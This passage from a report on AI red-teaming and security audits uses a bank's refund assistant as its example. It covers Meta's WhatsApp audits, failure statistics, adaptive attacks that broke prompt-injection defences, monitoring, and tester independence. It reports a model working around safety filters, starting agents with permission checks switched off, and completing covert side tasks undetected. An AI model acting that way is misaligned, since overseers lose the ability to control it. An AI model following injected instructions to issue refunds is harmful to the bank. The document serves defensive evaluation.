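| Without three NCC Group findings that were outside Trail of Bits' scope | 18 | 28 | 7 | 68 | 29 |
| With three flaws that NCC Group described but did not number | 24 | 28 | 10 | 65 | 23 |

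The third row shows the effect of differing scopes. Three of NCC Group's findings concern prompt injection or the filter that keeps private data out of exported logs, both of which Trail of Bits excluded. Trail of Bits could not have matched these findings, so including them lowers the apparent overlap and makes the estimate too high.

Fixes made between two audits have the same effect, because the second firm cannot find a flaw that is already gone. This probably mattered little here, because the audits overlapped and NCC Group worked from copies of the code taken at the start of its review. A client that hires one firm in spring and another in autumn would have to account for fixes made in between.

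Other problems make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but testers tend to find the same conspicuous ones. NCC Group reported four of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity flaws and only three of the other 20. If the firms overlapped more on conspicuous flaws, the number of obscure flaws left may be higher than estimated. Both firms also read Meta's design documents and talked to its engineers, who may have pointed them towards the same weak spots.

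Many of the estimated 37 missing findings could be low-severity or informational, as were 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings and 18 of NCC Group's 21, so the estimate does not mean there are 37 ways to steal messages. The small overlap between the two reports is safer to rely on. Both firms were experienced and had the source code, but NCC Group reported only a quarter of Trail of Bits' findings, and Trail of Bits only a third of NCC Group's. A bank that hires only one firm should therefore expect a second one to find more.

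All of this compares two outside firms. Neither report lists what Meta's own reviewers found, so the reports don't allow a comparison with an in-house team.

### What Meta's staff already knew

The reports contain some clues about the in-house work. Hess and colleagues mention that Meta had already put the code through internal review and red-team exercises. Meta's staff knew about at least three of the 42 flaws.

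Meta was already moving the distribution of encryption keys to an outside company when NCC Group reported that Meta could give users different keys. It was also working on an expiry policy when NCC Group reported that phones accepted outdated software images. NCC Group also found that a protected machine could skip the check against the public log by not supplying the required proof. A programmer had already left a comment beside that code with a task to remove the exception.

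The first two were among NCC Group's three most serious findings, and in both cases Meta paid outsiders to describe work already on its list. That can still be useful, since a written finding may move a task up the list. Meta had fixed all three by NCC Group's retests in April. A client can avoid some of the duplication by giving the testers its list of known problems, at least after they have had a chance to look for themselves.

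### Skills, assumptions and experience

The audits support the premise that the skills are scarce, with some qualifications. To find the firmware flaw, for instance, a tester had to know how AMD's processors sign attestations, and few companies employ anyone who would notice it. The phone read the firmware version from the attestation, where compromised firmware could report a newer version than its own. It never checked this against the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the compromised firmware could not alter.

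Meta does employ such people, since it built the system. Its staff also already knew the design, whereas Trail of Bits used two of its 12 engineer-weeks to study it and write a threat model. The bank's staff, by contrast, may never have attacked a language model, but they know which refunds are legitimate, which old program still holds customer addresses and which requests people approve with little checking. An outside firm would need days to learn this, or might never hear about it.

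An outside firm may also lack the right skills. NCC Group and Trail of Bits both specialise in security, yet each missed most of the other's findings. NCC Group assigned a dedicated AI team, while Trail of Bits had little reason to, given the scope of its work. A buyer should check who will do the work and what systems they have broken into before.

A start-up check in Meta's Private Processing shows why it helps to have testers who don't share the builders' assumptions. One program compares the model's weights and instructions with the public log, and the main service should start only if they match. Meta's engineers had added a configuration line to enforce this, but the tool that builds the machine's software ignored it. When Hess and colleagues altered a file, the check failed but the main service started anyway. Someone who had written the line, or had reviewed it and thought it correct,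 would have had less reason to test it.

Outsiders can also adopt their client's assumptions by reading its documents. Private Processing runs its models on Nvidia graphics processors, which can prove they are genuine. Trail of Bits found that the system never checked this proof, so an engineer could have inserted a fake device that copied users' data. NCC Group listed no such flaw. It asked Meta to document the network connections used by Nvidia's checking service, so its testers may have assumed the check was in place. Alternatively, Meta may have added the check before they looked.

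Experience with other systems clearly helped in at least one case. Meta's servers loaded models from pickle files, a format that can run code when opened. Trail of Bits had published research on attacks through such files since 2021. The firm recommended safer formats, and Meta moved to software that doesn't load pickle files. Trail of Bits also compared Meta's plans for resisting future quantum computers with those of Apple and Signal, and pointed to a list of permitted hardware connections in Intel's software as a model. An in-house team can read the same research, but a firm that repeatedly encounters the problem has more reason to check for it.

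### Access, presence and the power to fix

In-house testers often have much better access than outsiders. Here the difference was small for source code, which Meta gave to both firms, but larger for user data. WhatsApp collects details such as device type, country code and response times. Trail of Bits warned that an insider might combine them to single out one person's requests, though it had not reviewed all the data the app collects. Meta replied that it had seen no evidence that its logs could be used this way. Meta's own staff are best placed to test that claim because they can run the attack on real logs, which the company could hardly give to an outside firm without creating a new privacy problem.

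In-house teams have an advantage when a system changes, because they can follow every change while outside firms see the system only on particular days. When NCC Group retested Meta's expiry of old software images on 10 April 2025, every type of approval lasted 90 days. When Trail of Bits reviewed the same fix about two weeks later, approvals for the protected machine's image lasted three weeks. Meta had apparently tightened the rule in between.

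Private Processing has also gained new uses, including WhatsApp's AI writing help. heise online cited the two audits in its coverage of that feature. The auditors had examined the shared infrastructure, but the model instructions that NCC Group reviewed were for summarising messages. Meta's technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), reached its third version on 20 October 2026, almost 14 months after the final audit reports. Unless Meta pays for another audit with each new feature, its own testers have to test what the earlier audits didn't cover.

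Only a system's owner can change its code. Meta's engineers made all the fixes for Trail of Bits' findings, and Trail of Bits had confirmed most of them within about three months of finishing its fieldwork. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. In the August 2025 report, however, two of the eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved. Meta could not yet fully prove which processors it was using, and outsiders could not rebuild the protected machine's software from its source code to check it. Meta may have finished this work since then, or Trail of Bits may have considered the partial fixes sufficient.

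A company that can fix a flaw can also decide to leave it. Both firms recommended padding the encrypted messages so their length would reveal less. Meta told both that the impact was too small and did not add it. Meta also kept an older version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because the latest one slowed the system considerably. Trail of Bits had found no way to expose users' data through the old version, so Meta's choice seems reasonable. An outside firm could not have made that choice, because it would not have known how much the update would slow the system.

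### Microsoft, OpenAI and Singapore

A large company can get some of the advantages of an outside firm from an in-house team. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, reported in January 2025 that it had tested more than 100 generative AI products. Testers who move between that many products gain much of the varied experience a consultant gets from many clients, and they do not have to defend a design they built themselves. In one case, the team found that a video-processing AI application relied on an outdated component, which an attacker could use to send requests into the internal network.

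Microsoft's red team has also worked more closely with developers than most consultants could. While the company was preparing its Phi-3 language models in 2024, the red team attacked them, the developers retrained them on the results, and the team attacked again. This cycle requires testers available for months and developers willing to change the model. A bank with one AI assistant could copy the cycle on a small scale, but its staff would not gain the experience of testing 100 products.

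OpenAI relied more on outside individuals. It began inviting external experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and described its approach in a paper in November 2024. For the GPT-4o model, it recruited more than 100 testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. An ordinary security department doesn't have that range, which matters because a model may refuse a request in English but accept it in another language. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings become outdated as models change, so it also used them to build automated tests that its staff could repeat.

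In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a computer. By combining these conventional flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the testers could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre is not a hired firm, but the case supports the argument for specialists who understand both ordinary software and language models, because either kind of flaw alone would have looked less dangerous.

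In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs had to decide together which failures mattered, and they often found that no suitable test data existed. The specialists knew how to measure a model's behaviour, but to design a sensible test they needed the organisations to explain what a harmful mistake would look like in a hospital or a bank. Many of the tests examined reliability rather than resistance to attack. The pilot also had no comparison group of organisations that tested alone, so it doesn't show how many more flaws a pair finds.

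### How the bank could compare the two

The bank can make the comparison that is missing from the public evidence. Its own staff would test the assistant first and give their list of findings to someone outside the project. The outside firm would then test the same version, with the same scope, without seeing that list. Halfway through the firm's test, the bank would compare the two lists and give the firm the in-house list so that it does not spend the rest of its time rediscovering known problems.

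Suppose the staff find 12 flaws, the firm finds 15 by the halfway point, and six appear on both lists. Together they have found 21 different flaws, and the formula gives a total of about 29, which would leave eight that neither side found. That number would be even less certain than the one for WhatsApp, because employees and outsiders tend to look in different places, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

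The findings that only one team made would be more useful than the total. If only the firm found the prompt injections, the bank needs to train its staff or keep buying that skill. If only the staff found that the refund service still accepted requests from a retired program, the firm probably needed a better briefing or more time with the people who run the service.

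## What a report with few or no findings proves

Suppose the outside firm spends nine days attacking the bank's assistant and finds no way to get a refund that the rules forbid. This shows only that these testers, with the access, time and methods they had, got no such refund from the version they attacked. It doesn't prove that nobody can get one. If a tester had obtained a forbidden £500 refund, one entry in the refund service's log would have been enough to prove that the system had a weakness.

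CSET compares AI red teaming with hiring people to break into a bank vault. If the team gets in, it has demonstrated a weakness. Failure is some evidence that the security works, but how much depends on what the bank gave the team. A team with lockpicks and rope can test the building, but it might need personnel files to learn whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault. If the team has the wrong tools, its failure can give the bank a false sense of security.

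### Five possible outcomes

"No findings" can also describe quite different results. The table applies the five outcomes from the workflow of Allahbakhsh and colleagues to a rule that the assistant must not issue refunds above £50.

| Outcome | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A complaint email repeatedly gets the assistant to issue a £500 refund | Fix the weakness and retest |
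| Conditional penetration | The email works only when staff have switched on automatic approval | Change the setting, reduce the assistant's permissions or add a human check |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The email gets the assistant to request £500, but the refund service refuses | Monitor, test further or give the assistant less authority |
| Non-security model failure | The assistant misreads an amount and issues £500, but nobody can show how an outsider would cause this | Pass the problem to quality assurance |
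| No observed penetration | No attempt leads to a refund above £50 | Record the conditions of the test and claim nothing beyond them |

If a bank's assistant requested a £500 refund in every trial but the refund service rejected each request, a firm could truthfully report no confirmed penetration. A single programming error in the refund service could then lose the bank money. The bank should therefore ask how many trials ended in each outcome, as well as how many findings there were.

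A single example may be enough to prove a serious weakness, but failed attempts can't prove that none exists, however many the testers make. More trials do limit how high an attack's success rate could plausibly be. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend choosing the number of trials based on how much harm a failure would do and how much the system's behaviour varies.

### What 300 failed attempts establish

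Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, regardless of what happened in the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%, because if the true rate were above 1%, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. The true rate may be far below 1%, or zero, but 300 attempts are not enough to show that.

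If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The next table shows how slowly more testing improves the guarantee. Its last column assumes the worst case, in which the true success rate equals the bound.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds |
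|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, the testers need about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker can make. The criminal with 500 fake accounts and 20 messages per account could send 10,000 messages, so the bank would need about 584,000 test messages with no successes, which no firm could do by hand.

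The same method applies to a report with only a few successes. One success in 300 attempts is a measured rate of 0.3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%. Two successes raise that bound to about 2.1%. Blocking those two attacks doesn't produce a clean result, because the fixed assistant is a new version that needs its own trials.

Anthropic reported that attacks on its Opus 5 model failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. This is an impressive result for software that reads hostile web pages, but attacks could still succeed one time in 50. The bound holds only if the 129 scenarios resemble what attackers will do.

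### Attempts that are neither random nor independent

The 3/n calculation assumes that the testers drew their attempts at random from those a real attacker would make. Testers can't do this because nobody has a list of future attacks to draw from, so they pick attacks they know and often repeat them.

Testers need to repeat each message because, as Lempinen and colleagues point out, a single run can give an almost arbitrary verdict. Running each of ten messages 30 times gives a good estimate of how well those ten work, but it is not equivalent to testing 300 different messages. The sample for estimating the share of all possible messages that would work is still only ten, and the upper bound on that share is about 26%.

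Rare attacks cause a bigger problem. Suppose one message in 1,000 gets the refund every time, and the rest never do. Testers who try 300 different messages have a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one can get the refund every time by sending it again, or sell it to others. The bank's losses then have little to do with the average success rate over all messages, which is what the testers estimated.

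Real tests with repeated attempts can depart far from the formula. Gray Swan, a security firm, measured a strong prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

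The attacker therefore did worse than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios resisted every attack while others failed quickly. This is good news for a bank whose assistant resembles the resistant scenarios. It also makes a clean test less informative, since 300 failed attacks on one difficult target reveal little about an easier one. A tester who tried only once per scenario would have reported 4.7% for a model that a persistent attacker could beat in most cases.

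Newer models do much better. In a general Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But an attacker who can send complaint emails from new addresses all year can make far more than 15 attempts.

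Few developers have published figures of this kind. VentureBeat compared documents for earlier models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did not show how attack success changed with repeated attempts. Google's Gemini 3 card described greater resistance to prompt injection but gave no absolute success rates over repeated attempts. A bank that rents a model can ask its provider for attack success rates over the full range of repeated attempts, then have its own testers measure the same rates for the finished assistant.

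The curve also helps the bank decide how to limit attempts. If most attackers need ten tries, locking an account after two suspicious messages could stop many of them. Locking accounts doesn't protect the complaint mailbox, because an attacker doesn't need an account to write to it.

Different attacks can also succeed where earlier tests recorded no successes. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but the company sells security services and so has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, every earlier result of no successful attacks on that model depended as much on the attacks people had tried as on the model's defences.

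### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on adaptation. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included extra instructions in the model's prompt, training on known attacks, separate detectors that screened text, and checks that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

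For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attackers generated a text, tested it and repeatedly revised it based on the results. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on extra instructions had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For one model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the best let through 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69%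 of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The automated attackers had a large computing budget and could use the detectors' confidence in each verdict, advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how many resources it would take, and a thief after one small refund may not use a day of computing time to get it. However, the human participants succeeded with limited information and feedback. Secrecy made one hidden check harder to beat, but automated search still reached 76% without any information about how the defence worked, compared with 95% with full information.

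The percentages shouldn't be applied to the bank's assistant, because the researchers tested each defence in isolation, used different benchmarks for different defences, and worked with models that are now old. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is more likely to persist, because attackers can study any published defence. The *BrowseSafe++* experiments showed a similar gap for browser agents.

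Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The harder the testers tried, the stronger the evidence their failure provides. "We ran 300 attacks" could mean an afternoon spent running a downloaded list or a week of careful work on three ideas. A useful report therefore states how many different attacks the testers tried, how often they revised each one, what feedback they saw and whether people or programs made the revisions.

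Running the same attacks with the safeguards switched off also helps in interpreting a report with few or no findings. If the attacks fail even then, their failure against the assistant with its safeguards on is no evidence that the safeguards work.

### Claims that are easier to test

The bank can get stronger evidence by asking the firm to check that the refund service rejects any request above £50. That claim depends on a short piece of ordinary code, while the claim that the assistant never requests a forbidden refund depends on how a model responds to every message anyone might write. Testers can read the code, look for other routes to the payment system, and send requests for £50, £50.01, a negative amount and an amount in another currency.

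If every request has to pass the check, clever wording cannot get a larger refund through it. The conclusion still depends on the testers having found every route, and on the rule covering what the bank cares about, since an attacker might collect 100 refunds of £50 each. A competent tester can largely settle both questions in a few days, which is not true of the model's behaviour. A report with no findings about the refund service can therefore be much stronger evidence than one with no findings about the chat window, even if the testers made fewer attempts.

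### How a clean report goes out of date

Even a careful test examines a system for only a few days. One person on a nine-day engagement works about 70 hours, while OpenAI's original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers, according to VentureBeat. Hours measure effort rather than coverage, but a short engagement leaves little time to revise a failed attack. A criminal can return to the problem later, when someone publishes a new technique. Outsiders kept finding new attacks on the Comet browser for months after its audit.

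The bank can also lose part of the testing window to missing credentials or a broken test environment. If the testers couldn't send emails to the assistant until day seven, a lack of email findings is weak evidence that the channel is secure. The report should therefore give the date each channel became available.

Model updates can make the results obsolete sooner than the bank expects. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released an upgrade on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A bank that commissioned a test in September, received the report in October and fixed its assistant in early November could have had a new model to test a week later.

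The safeguards around a model can change too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. Both can be true if most of the difference comes from harmless requests that the older safeguards blocked by mistake. But the bank cannot tell from these figures whether a particular attack that used to be blocked would now reach the model, so it would have to run that attack again.

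Testers can easily overlook a model update during the test. If the provider changes the model after 150 of the 300 attempts, only the remaining 150 test the version that stays in use. If none of them succeed, the upper bound on the attack success rate for that version is 2% rather than 1%, so the firm should report separate totals for each version.

Outside tests of an advanced AI model before release may also cover a version other than the one sold. The results in Anthropic's September card come from the final version of its model unless otherwise noted, but the company also gives outside evaluators different versions, with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Testing these versions can help show the risks of the underlying model, but a buyer should still ask whether the outsiders tested the version on sale.

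The bank's own changes can alter the attack success rate even if the model stays the same. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and on 2.09% with them. The rates differed by an order of magnitude across the four settings Anthropic measured. The bank has no good reason to expect the old success rate to hold if it gives its assistant a web browser. Adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions may have a smaller effect, but the bank cannot tell how small from the earlier trials.

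Printing the tested configuration on the report's first page lets the bank identify which conclusions no longer apply when part of it changes. After a model update, for example, a finding about an unchanged password system may still be useful, but a clean injection test probably isn't.

### One-off tests, continuous testing, bounties and monitoring

A one-off engagement gives experienced people time to study the assistant and combine weaknesses in ways no test script includes, but the bank has no coverage after the engagement ends. Continuous automated testing fills part of that gap by rerunning known attacks whenever the assistant changes. It can also make tens of thousands of attempts, which human testers can't.

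Many automated tools can run only the attacks their makers included. A CSET review of 23 AI red-teaming resources and related tools found that those built around fixed sets of prompts were convenient but could not adapt to new methods unless a developer updated them, and many had no active developer. More than half of the tools for running tests used AI to score the results, and none explicitly supported human scoring. A bank that runs one of these tools every night may therefore collect hundreds of clean reports that all miss the same flaws.

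OpenAI trained a more capable automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, but the average for indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests was 3.77%, roughly 75 times as high. An automated test that covered only the chat window would have missed most of the danger. These percentages come from OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure a customer's probability of suffering a breach.

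A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, brings in more people and more ideas. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against another, which suggests what a crowd can do. But bounty hunters choose what to attack, and they may prefer an easy web flaw to a long study of the refund process. They also normally can't see the bank's internal documents. The bank also has to give them a safe copy of the assistant, because strangers shouldn't practise on real customers' accounts.

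If nobody reports a flaw to the bank's bounty programme for six months, that proves very little. The bank doesn't know whether 1,000 people tried or none did, so it can't calculate 3/n. It also needs staff to check any reports that arrive. Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and a researcher later claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

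According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Monitoring has the advantage of covering what people actually do with the live system. After that dispute, Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is another negative result, and its reliability depends on whether the reviewers could recognise a successful attack. If the bank's monitor looks only for refunds above £50, it will miss an attacker who collects many smaller ones.

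Monitoring can catch events so rare that a test would probably miss them. Anthropic's September card describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission controls, or started other agents with permission checks switched off. Nobody had attacked the model, and the cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A test of 300 outputs would have had at most a 3% chance of including one. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

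The bank should therefore monitor the live assistant as well as retest it after changes, and it can add a bug bounty once it has staff to handle the reports. It should add suspicious emails that the monitoring catches, along with variations on them, to the automated test set so that the tests keep up with current attacks.

All of these methods can miss the first use of a new attack. The bank can limit the damage by capping the assistant's total daily refunds and delaying each payment long enough for staff to cancel suspicious refunds. Testers can check both safeguards by assuming the attacker already controls the assistant and measuring how much money leaves the bank before someone stops the attack.

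## Whether a paid, long-term partner can be independent

A clean report is also weaker evidence if the firm had a reason to leave something out. Suppose the bank likes its testing firm and keeps hiring it. In January the firm reviews the assistant's design, in June it tests the prototype, and in October it writes a letter telling business customers that the assistant is safe to use. The bank pays for all of this and will soon decide who gets next year's work. If the letter describes the firm as independent, that could mean at least four things.

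### Four meanings of independence

Most people call testers independent if they didn't build the assistant and don't answer to anyone who did. An outside firm is independent in this sense almost by definition. The bank's own security staff can be too, as long as they don't report to the manager whose launch date depends on the result.

A firm is financially independent of its client if its income would be the same whatever it reported. No hired firm fully meets that standard, which is one reason to class its work as second-party testing. A fixed fee helps because the client owes the same amount whatever the firm finds, but the firm may still be thinking about next year's fee.

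Accountants also worry about reviewing their own earlier advice, a danger they call self-review. If the security firm suggested in January that a separate program should handle refunds, it is judging its own idea when it tests the system in October. Even honest testers may not look very hard for flaws in a design they believe in.

The firm or its owner may also have a conflict of interest if it sells a product that the test result could help or hurt, such as a security filter or a rival model.

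| Independence from | Design review, January | Prototype test, June | Launch letter, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The development team | Strong | Strong, unless the testers have started writing the fixes | Weaker after ten months of working together |
| The client's money | Rarely a problem, since the bank wants good advice | Rarely a problem if only the bank reads the report | Weak: the bank needs a "yes" and next year's contract is open |
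| Its own earlier advice | Nothing to defend yet | The firm tests a design it helped to shape | The firm vouches for its own design advice, tests and proposed fixes |
| Competing interests | It may recommend its owner's products | It may exaggerate flaws that those products fix | It may favour a model that its owner sells |

The firm can therefore be a good adviser in January but badly placed to vouch for the launch in October, even if its staff are the same people and just as honest.

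### How repeat business could soften a report

The argument that payment softens reports comes down to a comparison of two risks. Let F be the future business the firm expects from the bank, and d the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. Let R be what the firm would lose if an omission came to light, and q the chance that it does. Softening the report pays if:

d × F > q × R

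Suppose the firm expects £300,000 of work from the bank over the next few years, and a harsh report would make the bank 20 percentage points more likely to leave. A harsh report would then cost the firm £60,000 on average. If being exposed for softening the report would cost it £5 million in other business, softening is profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 1.2%.

The incentive can work even if nobody does this calculation. A tester can soften a report without lying, by rating a flaw medium instead of high or abandoning a promising attack a day early. Such choices are hard to detect afterwards with an AI system. If a criminal later succeeds with an attack that the firm recorded as a failure, the firm can plausibly reply that model outputs vary. Confidentiality terms make exposure even less likely.

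The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, and a firm that depends on its reputation may put R much higher than £5 million. Fields that have relied on paid checkers for longer can help show whether the incentive changes what people write.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen collapsed in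 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a verdict that the Supreme Court overturned in 2005.

The story fits the argument, but the fees explain less than they seem to. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $9 billion a year, so Enron's $52 million was well under 1%, and the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. The partner in charge of the account and his Houston office depended on Enron far more. The incentive that matters is therefore that of the person who signs the report, who may have a much stronger reason to keep the client than the firm does.

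A single scandal such as Enron can't show how often payment changes a report, because it has no comparison group. Enron is also often cited as a warning against selling advice and audits together, but the audit fee alone was large enough to create a conflict, and many other companies bought both services from one firm without a disaster.

### The Gujarat trial

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did have a comparison group. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new arrangement had four parts:

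- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- **Backchecks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks more closely earned more.

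Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings in both groups. The table gives their estimates of the share of readings within the legal limit.

| Arrangement | According to the auditors | According to the repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors wrongly passed more than a quarter of the readings. The reform cut this by about 80%. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the unreformed group reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the repeat readings showed 59% above it. These auditors placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, which suggests that many wrote down a number that would pass.

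Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from better auditors joining the reformed group. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

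Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no control group received the other three changes without them. Some misreporting continued after the reform. Most of the plants made textiles, and all were in a single state where an audit often sold for less than the cost of doing the measurements.

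Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings for companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies themselves and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is closer to the worry about a long-term partner because it connects the size of future fees to the bias, although the researchers could not assign the fees at random.

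A pollution reading is easier to check than a penetration test, because a second team can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas. If the bank's testers never tried an attack through the complaint mailbox, no measurement in their report would look wrong. The chance of exposure, q, is therefore probably lower for the testers than it was for Gujarat's auditors, which is a reason to take the Gujarat result seriously even though textile mills and chatbots are very different.

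### A report for the bank and a report for its customers

Security firms can reasonably reply that the plants in Gujarat bought audits because the law required them to, and wanted a pass. A bank that orders a penetration test for its own use wants to know how a thief could get a refund, because the bank will bear the loss if the testers miss the way in. A harsh report therefore makes the bank more likely to hire the firm again, so d in the earlier sum becomes negative.

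Published engagements are consistent with the reply. The firms that audited Comet and WhatsApp's AI features reported serious flaws to the companies paying them. But companies decide which reports to publish, and often wait until they have fixed the worst problems. These cases therefore show that a paid firm can write a candid report, but not how many do.

The reply also implies the opposite bias. A firm that wins work by alarming its clients may rate trivial flaws as serious and waste the programmers' time.

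The incentive reverses when the report is for business customers or regulators. They want to know whether the assistant is secure, and the bank wants them to conclude that it is. Every serious finding then hurts the bank, even after it has fixed the flaw, so the bank, like the plants, has a reason to prefer a firm that finds little.

One engagement can easily serve both purposes. The bank's head of security may want every flaw documented while the manager responsible for the launch wants none, and the firm's renewal depends on which of them signs the contract. A report's purpose can also change later if the sales team starts sending it to customers. When the contract promises a summary for customers, the testers know throughout the work that a serious finding will embarrass the person paying them.

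### When the tester's owner sells something else

A firm can resist pressure from its clients and still have an owner with interests of its own. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for prompt injection, data leaks and similar problems. The deal was then still subject to the usual closing conditions. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo was reportedly worth $86 million in July 2025 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*).

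Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 employees and that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Both companies promised to continue the free open-source version, and the founders added that it would still support models from many providers.

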